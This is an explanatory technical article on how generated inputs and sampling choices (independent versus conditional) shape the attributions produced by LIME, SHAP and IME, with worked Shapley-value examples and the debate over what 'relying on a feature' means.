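# How generated inputs affect whether LIME, SHAP and IME show what a model relies on

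## How LIME, SHAP and IME query a model with generated inputs

LIME, SHAP and IME explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and one input, such as a loan applicant's record, and gives every feature of that input (age, income, past defaults) a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. This score is called the feature's attribution, and sorting the features by the size of their scores gives a ranking. All three methods work with any type of model because they use only its inputs and outputs. They are in demand in medicine, banking, insurance and similar fields, where the most accurate models, such as neural networks and random forests, are also the hardest to interpret.

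IME (Interactions Method for Explanation) is the oldest of the three methods. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) introduced the sampling procedure that makes it practical. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is partly based on IME, since its precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), extends the game-theoretic method of Štrumbelj and his colleagues.

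Most models need a value for every input, so measuring a feature's contribution by removing it requires a replacement value. The procedure that supplies this value is the data generator. It may add random noise, borrow a value from another record, or sample from a second model trained to imitate the data. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, and describes each by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. The generator is part of the first choice, and a user can replace it without changing the rest of the method.

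In 2009 Štrumbelj and his colleagues avoided the need for a generator by retraining the model on every subset of the features and comparing the predictions. This requires the training data, the learning algorithm and, for ten features, about a thousand models. The scores also describe a family of retrained models instead of the one in use. For these reasons, the 2010 version of IME instead queried the original model with altered inputs.

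### LIME

LIME approximates the model near the explained input with a linear function and reports that function's coefficients as the attributions. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) describes the steps for tabular data. LIME first rescales numerical features to mean 0 and variance 1, and recodes each categorical feature as 1 where a record has the same value as the explained input and 0 where it differs. It then generates many artificial records around the real one by adding a separate draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each feature. The model produces an output for every one of these records.

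Records close to the explained input should count for more, so each generated record z receives a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the explained input x:

π(z) = exp( −d(x, z) / σ² )

The parameter σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Writing f for the explained model and g for the linear stand-in, LIME picks the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the generated records and Ω is a penalty on complicated functions. This is ordinary weighted least squares with a penalty attached. If the coefficient for income comes out large and positive, then raising income tended to raise the model's output across the cloud. One fit yields all the attributions together, which makes LIME fast, though Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja warn that a straight line may describe the model poorly where its decision boundary is complicated.

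By default, the commonly used LIME software sorts each continuous feature into bins, according to Covert and colleagues. It alters a continuous feature by drawing a value from a different bin, and a categorical feature by drawing a different category. The features still vary independently of one another, as they do under plain noise, but each replacement now depends on the value it replaces because it cannot equal the original. Covert and colleagues therefore hold that LIME does not fully remove a feature from the model.

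### The value function and the Shapley value

SHAP and IME build on a different quantity. Choose a set S of features and keep them at the explained input's values. The generator supplies the remaining features, many times over, and the model's outputs are averaged. Written as a function of the chosen set, this average is the value function:

v(S) = average over generated records r of f( x on the features in S, r on all the others )

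When every feature is kept, v is the prediction to be explained, and when none is kept, it is the model's average output over the generated inputs. An explanation divides the difference between these two values among the features.

The simplest way to divide a model's output among its features is to remove one feature at a time and record how much the output drops, but this can miss features the model relies on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of a model that returns 1 if either of two yes/no features equals 1. For the input (1, 1), hiding either feature leaves the output at 1 because the other feature still equals 1. Both features therefore get a score of zero, although nothing else could have produced the output. To avoid this, a method has to look at every combination of kept features.

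The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, does so. For n features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second factor is the change in average output when feature i joins the kept set. The first is a weight, and it has a plain meaning: if the features join in random order, it is the probability that exactly those in S have joined before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i brings on joining, over all orders of joining.

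Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties. The scores add up to the difference between v with all features and v with none. Two features receive equal scores if adding either one to any set that contains neither changes v by the same amount. A feature that never changes v receives zero. If two games are added together, each feature's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two games. All four properties hold relative to v, which depends on the generator, and the theorem does not restrict where the generated values come from.

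Suppose the generator in the two-feature example draws each feature independently as 0 or 1 with equal chance. The four possible inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), are then equally likely. The model returns 0 for the first and 1 for the rest.

- With nothing kept, v = (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4.
- With only the first feature kept at 1, the output is always 1, so v = 1.
- With only the second feature kept at 1, again v = 1.
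- With both kept, v = 1.

For n = 2, both weights in the formula equal 1/2. The first feature's contribution is therefore ½ · (1 − 3/4) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1/8. By symmetry, the second feature's contribution is also 1/8. The two contributions sum to 1/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average output of 3/4.

Changing the generator in this example can change the attributions even though the model stays the same. The model returns 0 only on (0, 0). If the generator produces (0, 0) with probability q, then v with nothing kept is 1 − q, and each feature's attribution is q/2. In a population where at least one of the two features always equals 1, a generator faithful to the population never produces (0, 0), so both attributions are zero.

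### Kernel SHAP

SHAP is a family of methods. The member that works with any model is Kernel SHAP, and it reaches the Shapley values by way of LIME's weighted regression. It represents every choice of kept features as a string of zeros and ones, with 1 for kept and 0 for removed, and fits the linear function

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

to the values v(S). The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the attributions. What turns LIME's fit into a calculation of Shapley values is the choice of weights. A set with s kept features out of n receives a weight proportional to

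1 / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

where C(n, s) is the number of different sets of that size. There is no complexity penalty and no distance between records. Very small and very large sets weigh the most: with ten features, a set that keeps a single feature counts seventy times as much as a set that keeps five. For the empty set and the full set the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the fitted function has to match v exactly at both ends. In the example above that fixes φ₀ at 3/4 and the sum of φ₁ and φ₂ at 1/4. The two middle values of v are equal, so the best fit splits the quarter evenly and arrives at 1/8 each, as the Shapley formula did.

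Kernel SHAP computes v(S) using a generator that draws on the background set D, a collection of stored records. For each record d in D, the generator replaces the removed features in the explained input with d's values, and Kernel SHAP runs the model on the result. v(S) is the mean of the outputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja describe making the background set with k-means clustering, which sorts the training records into a user-chosen number of groups, k, and represents each group by its centre.

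The background set is compressed to reduce the number of times the model must run. Twenty features allow about a million kept sets, so a complete calculation with 100 background records would take about 105 million runs. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the kept sets, and a short background set reduces the number of runs further. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja list three drawbacks of this compression. The set cannot grow beyond the number of clusters in the data. Each centre is an average of real records, so it may not be a record that could occur. The centres also represent the density of the data poorly, since most of the records may be in one cluster.

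The formal definition of SHAP sets v(S) to the model's expected output given the kept values. This requires conditional sampling, which draws the removed features from their distribution among records that share the kept values. As Covert and colleagues point out, Kernel SHAP instead draws them from the background set without regard to the kept values. This is independent sampling, and it is the default in the SHAP software. According to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. Researchers disagree about which of them SHAP should use.

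### IME

IME computes the same Shapley values without any regression. It works directly from the reading of the formula as an average over orders of joining. To score feature i, it repeats four steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random record w.
3. Build two inputs. Both take the explained input's values for every feature ahead of i in the order, and w's values for every feature behind it. They differ only in feature i, where the first input has the explained value and the second has w's value.
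4. Run the model on both and subtract the second output from the first.

Suppose the explained input is (3, 5, 7), the random record is (2, 4, 6), and we are scoring feature 3. If the random order is 1, 3, 2, feature 1 comes before feature 3 and keeps its value from the explained input, while feature 2 comes after and takes its value from the random record. The two generated inputs are then (3, 4, 7) and (3, 4, 6), which differ only in feature 3. The difference between the model's outputs on them is one sample, and the attribution is the mean of such differences.

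For the either-or model, there are two possible orders and four equally likely records, which gives eight pairs of order and record for each feature. The two outputs are the same in seven of these pairs. The output changes from 0 to 1 only when the scored feature comes first in the order and the record is (0, 0). The attribution is therefore 1/8 again, and it comes entirely from that one generated record.

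Real problems have too many feature orders and records for IME to go through them all, so it draws a random sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature bring 99 per cent of the attributions within 0.01 of their true values, however many features there are. In their experiments, about a thousand draws per feature gave a reasonably low error. Each feature needs its own draws, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of features. For one heart-disease data set with 279 features, explaining a single prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop of the time.

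Papers on IME differ on which records w can be. The 2010 paper assumes a uniform distribution of feature values, and its algorithm draws w from the whole feature space, which contains every combination of those values. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) instead use an unspecified distribution p, requiring only that the features be independent under p, and their algorithm selects w "at random". Later descriptions also differ. Covert and colleagues classify the 2010 version as uniform sampling. In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, which presents a software package that includes IME, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) writes that the values come from the existing set of values. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja define w as a record from the training set.

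Drawing inputs uniformly and sampling them from training records can give different attributions even for a very simple model. The 2013 paper explains the output of the linear model f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average of its generated values. Uniform draws between −1 and 1 average zero, so the attributions are 1 and −1, which are equal in size. If x₁ averages 1/2 in the training records and x₂ averages zero, sampling from those records gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and leaves x₂ at −1, so x₂ ranks first.

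### The large house at a low price

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use houses to show what goes wrong when a generator ignores the ties between features. Their data set has two features, the size of a house and its price, and the price rises with the size. Suppose a model uses the two to predict how many weeks a house will take to sell, and the input to explain is a house of 300 square metres at €900,000. Let the background set hold four records:

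| Size (m²) | Price (€) | Input the model receives when size is kept and price removed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150,000 | 300 m² at €150,000 |
| 90 | 240,000 | 300 m² at €240,000 |
| 120 | 330,000 | 300 m² at €330,000 |
| 280 | 850,000 | 300 m² at €850,000 |

Three of the four combinations in the table are houses that the market hardly ever offers, even though each price is realistic on its own, as is the size of 300 square metres. These three are out-of-distribution inputs, which have combinations of values that the real data would almost never contain. Removing the size and keeping the price creates the opposite mismatch, such as a 60-square-metre house at €900,000.

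A model learns from the combinations of feature values in its training data. Training doesn't correct its output for a mansion at the price of a small flat, so that output may be sensible or absurd. Two models that agree on every real house can differ widely on it. The value function still gives this output the same weight as any other. In the table, three quarters of v for "size kept" comes from such houses.

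LIME's noise has the same effect. If a house is two standard deviations above average in both size and price, and the noise adds half a standard deviation to its size and subtracts two from its price, the result is a very large house at an average price. LIME's distance weights help only in part, because distance does not measure plausibility. A record half a standard deviation higher than the explained house in both size and price gets the same weight as one that is half a standard deviation larger and half a standard deviation cheaper, though only the first follows the pattern of the market.

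The mismatch also occurs with real data, not only in invented examples. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used LIME's noise to generate new records from COMPAS, a data set of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores for their risk of reoffending. When they plotted the real and generated records together in two dimensions, the two groups were clearly different. In a second plot, inputs built from 14 k-means centres also resembled the real records less than inputs from a generator trained on the data did. Both plots cover the same data set, so they don't measure how common the mismatch is.

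### Whole records and splices

One remedy is to replace the noise or the k-means centres with records from a learned generator, a model trained to produce data like the real data. Even a perfect generator does not help LIME, SHAP and IME equally, because they use its output differently.

LIME can use whole generated records because its regression needs only a set of points near the explained input and the model's output at each. If the generator produces a plausible house of 280 square metres at €830,000, LIME passes that record to the model unchanged. Some generators cannot generate records near a given input and only produce records from the data as a whole. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use these too, and rely on LIME's distance weights to give nearer records more influence.

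The value function in SHAP and IME requires the kept features to stay at the values of the explained input. Only the removed features take their values from a generated record, so the methods use a whole record only when every feature is removed. Even a realistic generated record can therefore produce an unrealistic input. Suppose a generator produces a small house at a low price. The two values fit each other, but if Kernel SHAP keeps the explained size of 300 square metres and takes only the price from the record, the model again receives an implausibly cheap mansion. The same can happen with the records in the table above, although they could all be actual sales.

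How unrealistic a splice can be depends on how the replacement values are drawn. With a background set, they all come from one record, so they fit one another. Suppose the number of rooms is added as a third feature, and price and rooms are both removed. If the replacements come from a small flat, its price and number of rooms match each other and can conflict only with the size that was kept. IME's uniform sampling draws a value for each removed feature separately, so the number of rooms may not fit the price either. Splices are harmless if the features are independent of one another, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko assume in the 2013 paper, because a splice of two random records is then exactly as probable as a record drawn in the ordinary way. House size and price are not independent, and few pairs of features in medicine or lending would be.

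Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that splicing is why better generators helped SHAP less than LIME in some of their tests, though they did not isolate it from other differences between the two methods. To reduce the problem in SHAP, they generated the background set near the explained input. For the large house, most of the generated houses are then also large and expensive, so swapping in one of their prices leaves the record fairly realistic. The fix depends on how close the generated records are to the explained input, since a background house of 150 square metres still produces an unrealistic combination. As future work, they also suggest a more direct method, in which the kept values are fixed first and the generator fills in the rest to match.

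## Three meanings of a model relying on a feature

Filling in the removed features to match the kept ones would keep implausible houses out of the calculation, but it would also change what the attributions measure. Suppose a model predicts selling time from size and ignores price. Most houses at €900,000 are large, so when price is kept and size is removed, the generator fills in large sizes and the average output shifts. Price then receives part of the attribution even though the model doesn't use it. Whether this is an error depends on what "relying on a feature" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least three ways.

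### What each meaning counts

A model makes functional use of a feature if its output changes when that feature alone changes. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. Both definitions cover every input the model accepts, including unrealistic ones such as a mansion at the price of a small flat.

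Functional use on realistic inputs is the same test, except that the record must be one the data could produce both before and after the change. If the selling-time model ignored price except for houses below €500 per square metre, and the market had no such houses, the model would make functional use of price, but not on realistic inputs.

Carried information is what can be learned about a model's output from a feature's value, whether or not the model uses that feature. It can be measured for one feature by comparing the average output among records that share its value with the average output over all records. For example, price carries a good deal of information about the output of a model that uses only size, because price is related to size.

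A model can also use a feature that carries almost no information by itself. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) discusses a linear model that gives equal coefficients to two features with a strong negative correlation. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.9. Raising x₁ by one with x₂ fixed raises the output by one. But among records with x₁ = 1, x₂ averages −0.9, so the average output is 0.1.

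Independent sampling tests functional use, because adding a feature the model ignores to the kept set never changes v, so the feature's attribution is zero. Conditional sampling also gives credit for carried information. *DynSHAP* (2026) applies SHAP to models that predict when an event such as death will occur. It describes independent sampling as estimating what the model would predict after an intervention on the feature, and conditional sampling as estimating what it would predict for a realistic sample with that feature value. Neither rule isolates functional use on realistic inputs. Many users get independent sampling without choosing it, because it is the default in Kernel SHAP and, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.

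### A feature the model never reads

The example model f = x₁ returns its first feature and does not use its second. Both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The input to explain is (1, 1.5). This input is not unusual, because among records with x₁ = 1, x₂ has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

| Kept features | v, independent sampling | v, conditional sampling |
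|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.35 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in one entry. With x₂ kept at 1.5, independent sampling draws x₁ from the whole population, where it averages 0. Conditional sampling draws x₁ from records with x₂ = 1.5, where it averages 0.9 · 1.5 = 1.35. The Shapley formula then gives, for independent sampling,

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0

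and for conditional sampling

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1.35) = 0.325 and φ₂ = ½ · (1.35 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.675.

So the feature that the model never reads comes first. For any input (x₁, x₂), the same steps under conditional sampling give

φ₁ = ½ · x₁ + ½ · (x₁ − 0.9 x₂) = x₁ − 0.9 x₂ / 2

φ₂ = ½ · 0.9 x₂ + ½ · (x₁ − x₁) = 0.9 x₂ / 2

while independent sampling always gives x₁ and 0. The unread feature ranks first whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.9 x₂, which is true of about 36 per cent of the inputs in this population.

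On those inputs x₁ is still the better guide to the output, because knowing x₁ fixes the output exactly, whereas x₂ only allows an estimate. At (1, 1.5), x₂, which the model does not read, ranks first because its value is more extreme and leads to an estimate of 1.35 when the output is 1. If x₁ is added second, it reduces the estimate by 0.35, and this correction lowers φ₁. At (0.4, 1) the correction is large enough to make φ₁ negative, at −0.05, although the model's output rises one for one with x₁.

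Averaging over the population restores the expected order, in which the feature the model reads gets the larger share. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study a version of the Shapley value that divides the variance of a model's output, rather than a single prediction, among its features. For f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.9, the shares are 0.595 for x₁ and 0.405 for x₂, which the model does not read. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls the nonzero share for an unread feature "Shapley's joke" and treats it as useful for some purposes but a drawback for detecting spurious variables.

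The effect also appears with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of 25,535 people in a US health survey. They left body mass index out of the model but included it in the explanation. It scored zero with independent sampling but got a nonzero score with conditional sampling, because it correlates with features the model uses. Those features scored lower with conditional sampling than with independent sampling.

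Sundararajan and Najmi report a similar result for a model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features were dummies and all seven received non-zero attributions. Their evidence is less clear-cut because they averaged the model's output over training records that share the kept values. When every value in a record is unique, this procedure gives all features equal credit regardless of their correlations. Some of the credit may therefore come from sparse data rather than from information the dummies carry about other features.

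Plots of a feature's effect raise the same problem. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares three types, which can be applied to x₂ in this example. A partial dependence plot sets x₂ to each value in turn across all records and averages the outputs. It is flat, but many of the records it uses are implausible. An M plot averages the outputs of records that actually have each value of x₂, and it slopes upwards at 0.9. An accumulated local effects plot takes small steps in x₂ at records that already have nearby values, then adds up the resulting changes in output. It is also flat, and the records it uses stay close to the data.

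### One model, three rankings

In the last example, both forms of functional use rank x₁ first, but adding a third feature is enough to distinguish them. In the new example, x₁ and x₂ are unchanged, x₃ is independent with the same mean and variance, and the model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, which still ignores x₂. The table measures each meaning by a variance of the output across the population.

| Meaning | What varies | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Ranking |
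|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional use | the output, when this feature alone moves over its full range | 4 | 0 | 1 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |
| Functional use on realistic inputs | the output, when this feature moves as far as the values of the others allow | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |
| Carried information | the average output, given this feature's value | 4 | 3.24 | 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |

In the middle row, x₁ has a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 once x₂ is known, and doubling x₁ multiplies this by four, to 0.76. Knowing the other features doesn't reduce the variance of x₃, so it stays at 1 and x₃ moves to the top. Dividing the middle and bottom rows by the total variance of the output gives the total and first-order Sobol' indices, respectively, that Iooss and Prieur work with. These are standard measures in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output.

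Zhu and Apley would object to the 0.76. They want a measure that gives zero to absent features and never queries the model far from its training data, so they aim for functional use on realistic inputs. But they consider it just as serious an error to understate a feature because it correlates with others. They argue that the correlation may not last, for instance if someone later controls the two features separately. Their measure adds up the effects of small steps at real records, as the accumulated local effects plot does, and for a linear model it equals the coefficient squared times the feature's variance. x₁ therefore scores 4 again, and the ranking is the same as for functional use.

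The Sobol' index and Zhu and Apley's measure both use realistic inputs, or inputs very near them. The Sobol' index measures how much the output can change while the other features stay fixed. Zhu and Apley's measure covers the feature's whole range, which a real record can cross only if the correlated features change too. Both measures describe the model as a whole rather than a single prediction.

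### Two features that are always equal

In the next example, two sensors on the same machine each report 0 or 1. They have agreed in every record so far, with half the records at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The model returns f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. It also returns outputs for the two combinations missing from the records, f(1, 0) = a and f(0, 1) = b.

To explain (1, 1) with independent sampling, let the background set hold the two kinds of record in equal numbers.

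- With nothing kept, v = (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2.
- With only x₁ kept at 1, v = (a + 1) / 2.
- With only x₂ kept at 1, v = (b + 1) / 2.
- With both kept, v = 1.

The attributions are

φ₁ = ½ · ( (a + 1)/2 − 1/2 ) + ½ · ( 1 − (b + 1)/2 ) = (1 + a − b) / 4

φ₂ = (1 + b − a) / 4

and x₁ ranks first exactly when a is larger than b. Two outputs that never occur in use decide the ranking. Under conditional sampling, the removed sensor always takes the value of the kept one, so v equals 1 as soon as either is kept. Each sensor gets 1/4, whatever a and b are.

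| Model | a | b | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| returns x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| returns 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| erratic when the sensors disagree | 5 | 0 | 3/2 and −1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

All four models give the same output on every record in the data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the model in the first row to argue for independent sampling, because conditional sampling assigns importance to a sensor that the model ignores. Opponents of independent sampling worry about cases like the one in the last row.

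The details of independent sampling change the scores but not the gap between them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2016 method, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each removed value separately instead of taking them all from one background record. The average with nothing kept then also includes a and b, and the attributions become (3 + a − 3b)/8 and (3 + b − 3a)/8, which still differ by (a − b)/2.

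Functional use on realistic inputs is undefined, rather than zero, for these two sensors, because no two realistic inputs differ in only one of them. Testing x₁ alone would mean changing (1, 1) to (0, 1), which never occurs. The total Sobol' index is zero for both sensors, because knowing one fixes the value of the other, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that the model ignores both. Accumulated local effects don't help either, because they rely on small changes to a feature, and a sensor that reports only 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount.

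Exact dependencies like this are common in tables with calculated columns. For example, a patient's body mass index can't change while height and weight stay the same. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a third feature that is the product of the first two. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* excludes such cases by assuming that no input is a function of the others.

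We can still compute an attribution for the tied features as a group. If the two sensors enter the kept set together, their joint attribution is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for all four models, under conditional sampling and with the background set above.

Whether to group duplicate features matters, because under conditional sampling a duplicate can change how the other features rank. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas. For example, if the model is 2A + 3B, and A and B are independent with mean 0, then the attributions at A = B = 1 are 2 for A and 3 for B. If an exact copy of B is added as a third feature, B and its copy get 1.5 each, so A ranks first with 2, although no prediction has changed.

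### Debugging, auditing and learning about the data

Someone debugging a model usually wants to know about functional use, meaning which input to change to change the output. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise favors independent sampling for explaining a model and conditional sampling for explaining the system the model describes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the LendingClub platform will default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and then set as many as ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The ranking from independent sampling lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed because their model was a logistic regression, where setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the size of that feature's attribution under independent sampling. The test confirms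 that independent sampling measures functional use, but it does not show that a real applicant could change those features one at a time.

Debugging also requires deciding which inputs to count. For a fault that occurs in normal operation, functional use on realistic inputs is the better guide, because a model's response to impossible houses cannot have caused the fault. If the concern is that one of the two sensors may fail, the outputs to examine are a and b.

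An auditor checking for a forbidden feature may want to know whether the model reads the feature or whether its outputs follow the feature through other features. Functional use settles the first question. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional sampling can mislead here. An auditor who sees 0.675 for x₂ in the first example may accuse the model of using a feature it ignores. To find out whether any real applicant would have had a different result if only the forbidden feature had differed, the auditor needs to check functional use on realistic inputs. The auditor cannot answer this from the data if another feature duplicates the forbidden one.

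A lender can also drop the forbidden feature and still reproduce its effect through a correlated one, as in redlining, where the neighbourhood stands in for race. The model then makes no functional use of the forbidden feature, and the link shows up only as carried information. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional attributions for detecting such proxies, but add that simpler checks, such as correlation analysis, can also find them. The simpler checks look preferable, because a conditional attribution mixes use with carried information and depends on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of the same function would differ if only one included a harmless duplicate of the sensitive feature.

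When the aim is to learn about the data, carried information is the natural choice, because the process that produced the records matters more than the particular model. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent ones, because a causal gene that the model had dropped could still get credit through the genes correlated with it. Independent sampling did about as well when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

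A feature can score highly for carried information without being a cause. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a variable can have considerable predictive value on its own and add nothing once the others are known. This is true of x₂, which the model does not read. It accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in the output on its own, but adds nothing once x₁ is known. Carried information also concerns the model's output, so it describes the world only as well as the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model explained 35 per cent of the variance in disease progression, and no attribution of its predictions can account for the other 65 per cent.

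## The case for drawing removed features independently

Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake in the definition of SHAP, and trace it to a confusion between observing a value and setting one.

### Removing a feature as an intervention

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An attribution explains the model's output, not the event in the world that the output predicts.
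2. The inputs that the computer hands to the model cause that output.
3. Whoever runs the model can set any input to any value, whatever the true features of the person or house may be.
4. To measure what a cause does, one sets it and leaves the other causes as they would otherwise have been.
5. So while some features are kept, the removed ones should follow their ordinary distribution in the population, without regard to the kept values.

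The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for the true features of an object and for the inputs to the model, which are normally the same but can differ. If a clerk types 95 kg instead of 70 into a risk calculator, the blood pressure field doesn't change, although in a real patient another 25 kilograms might well raise it. The argument therefore relies only on the fact that the calculator's output depends on its fields, and doesn't require knowing how weight and blood pressure affect each other in the body.

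Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference marks the difference. E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y among cases where X₁ happens to equal x₁, and E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average of Y after someone has set X₁ to x₁. If a common cause ties X₁ to another input, observing X₁ also gives information about that input, while setting X₁ gives none. For a model f with the features in S kept and those in R removed, the result is

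E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where X_R follows its distribution in the whole population. The right-hand side is the value function under independent sampling. In the earlier model that returns x₁, setting x₂ to 1.5 leaves the average output at 0, whereas observing x₂ = 1.5 moves it to 1.35.

On this view, the procedure is meant to break the correlation between kept and removed features. The intervention doesn't act on the removed features, so they stay correlated with one another. This is a reason to take all their values from one background record, as Kernel SHAP does, rather than draw each one separately.

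Lundberg and Lee offered independent sampling as an approximation to SHAP's formal definition. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

Their experiments add little to the argument. In one, they took four features from a data set of smartphone motion readings with 10,299 records, trained a linear model on three of them to predict the fourth, and compared both kinds of attribution with a known answer. Independent sampling came closer, but the known answer was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Independent sampling calculates exactly this for a linear model, so the test would not persuade someone who doubts that it is the right target.

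*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) extends the causal analysis to conditional sampling and concludes that the method infers causation from correlation and that people should avoid it. This criticism is fair when someone reads a conditional attribution as the effect of changing a feature, but it does not apply to a reader who only wants to know what information a feature carries, because that reader makes no causal claim.

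The third premise also doesn't always hold in practice. If the software calculates body mass index from height and weight, a user can't set the index separately, although a programmer calling the model directly could.

### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi arrive at a similar preference without using causal language. They list properties that an attribution should have, stated in terms of the model. One is the dummy axiom, which requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output.

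Shapley's theorem guarantees a value of zero only for features that never change v. Features the model ignores always meet this condition under independent sampling, so they get zero, but they can change v under conditional sampling.

In one example, almost every record is (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and one very rare record is (5, 5). The model returns the square of the second feature, so its output is 25 at (5, 5) and about 2.5 on average. Either value alone identifies the rare record, so v, the average output over records that match the kept features, rises to 25 as soon as one feature is kept. Each feature receives half of the increase, 11.25, even though the first is a dummy that the model ignores.

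Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y in a population of three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conditional sampling gives y an attribution of 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), so raising y from 0 to 1 lowers its attribution by 24 even though it raises the output by 1. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 and is therefore associated with a high output. Independent sampling gives y attributions of −2/3 and 1/3, an increase of 1 that matches the increase in output.

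They also object that the conditional attributions of two functions don't add up to those of their sum, but this objection is weaker. Their example adds the function x to y² in the case with the rare record. If each function is explained using only the feature it depends on, y gets 22.5 from y² and nothing from x, but 13.25 from the sum. If both features are listed every time, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The discrepancy comes from changing the list of features, so it is the dummy problem again.

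Baseline Shapley replaces the values of removed features with those from one chosen record, the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies the dummy axiom, linearity, symmetry, invariance to units of measurement, and the rule that raising a feature's value never lowers its attribution if the function increases with that feature. Averaging its attributions over many baselines gives those of Kernel SHAP with independent sampling, which therefore also satisfies the dummy axiom, linearity and the rule about raising a feature's value.

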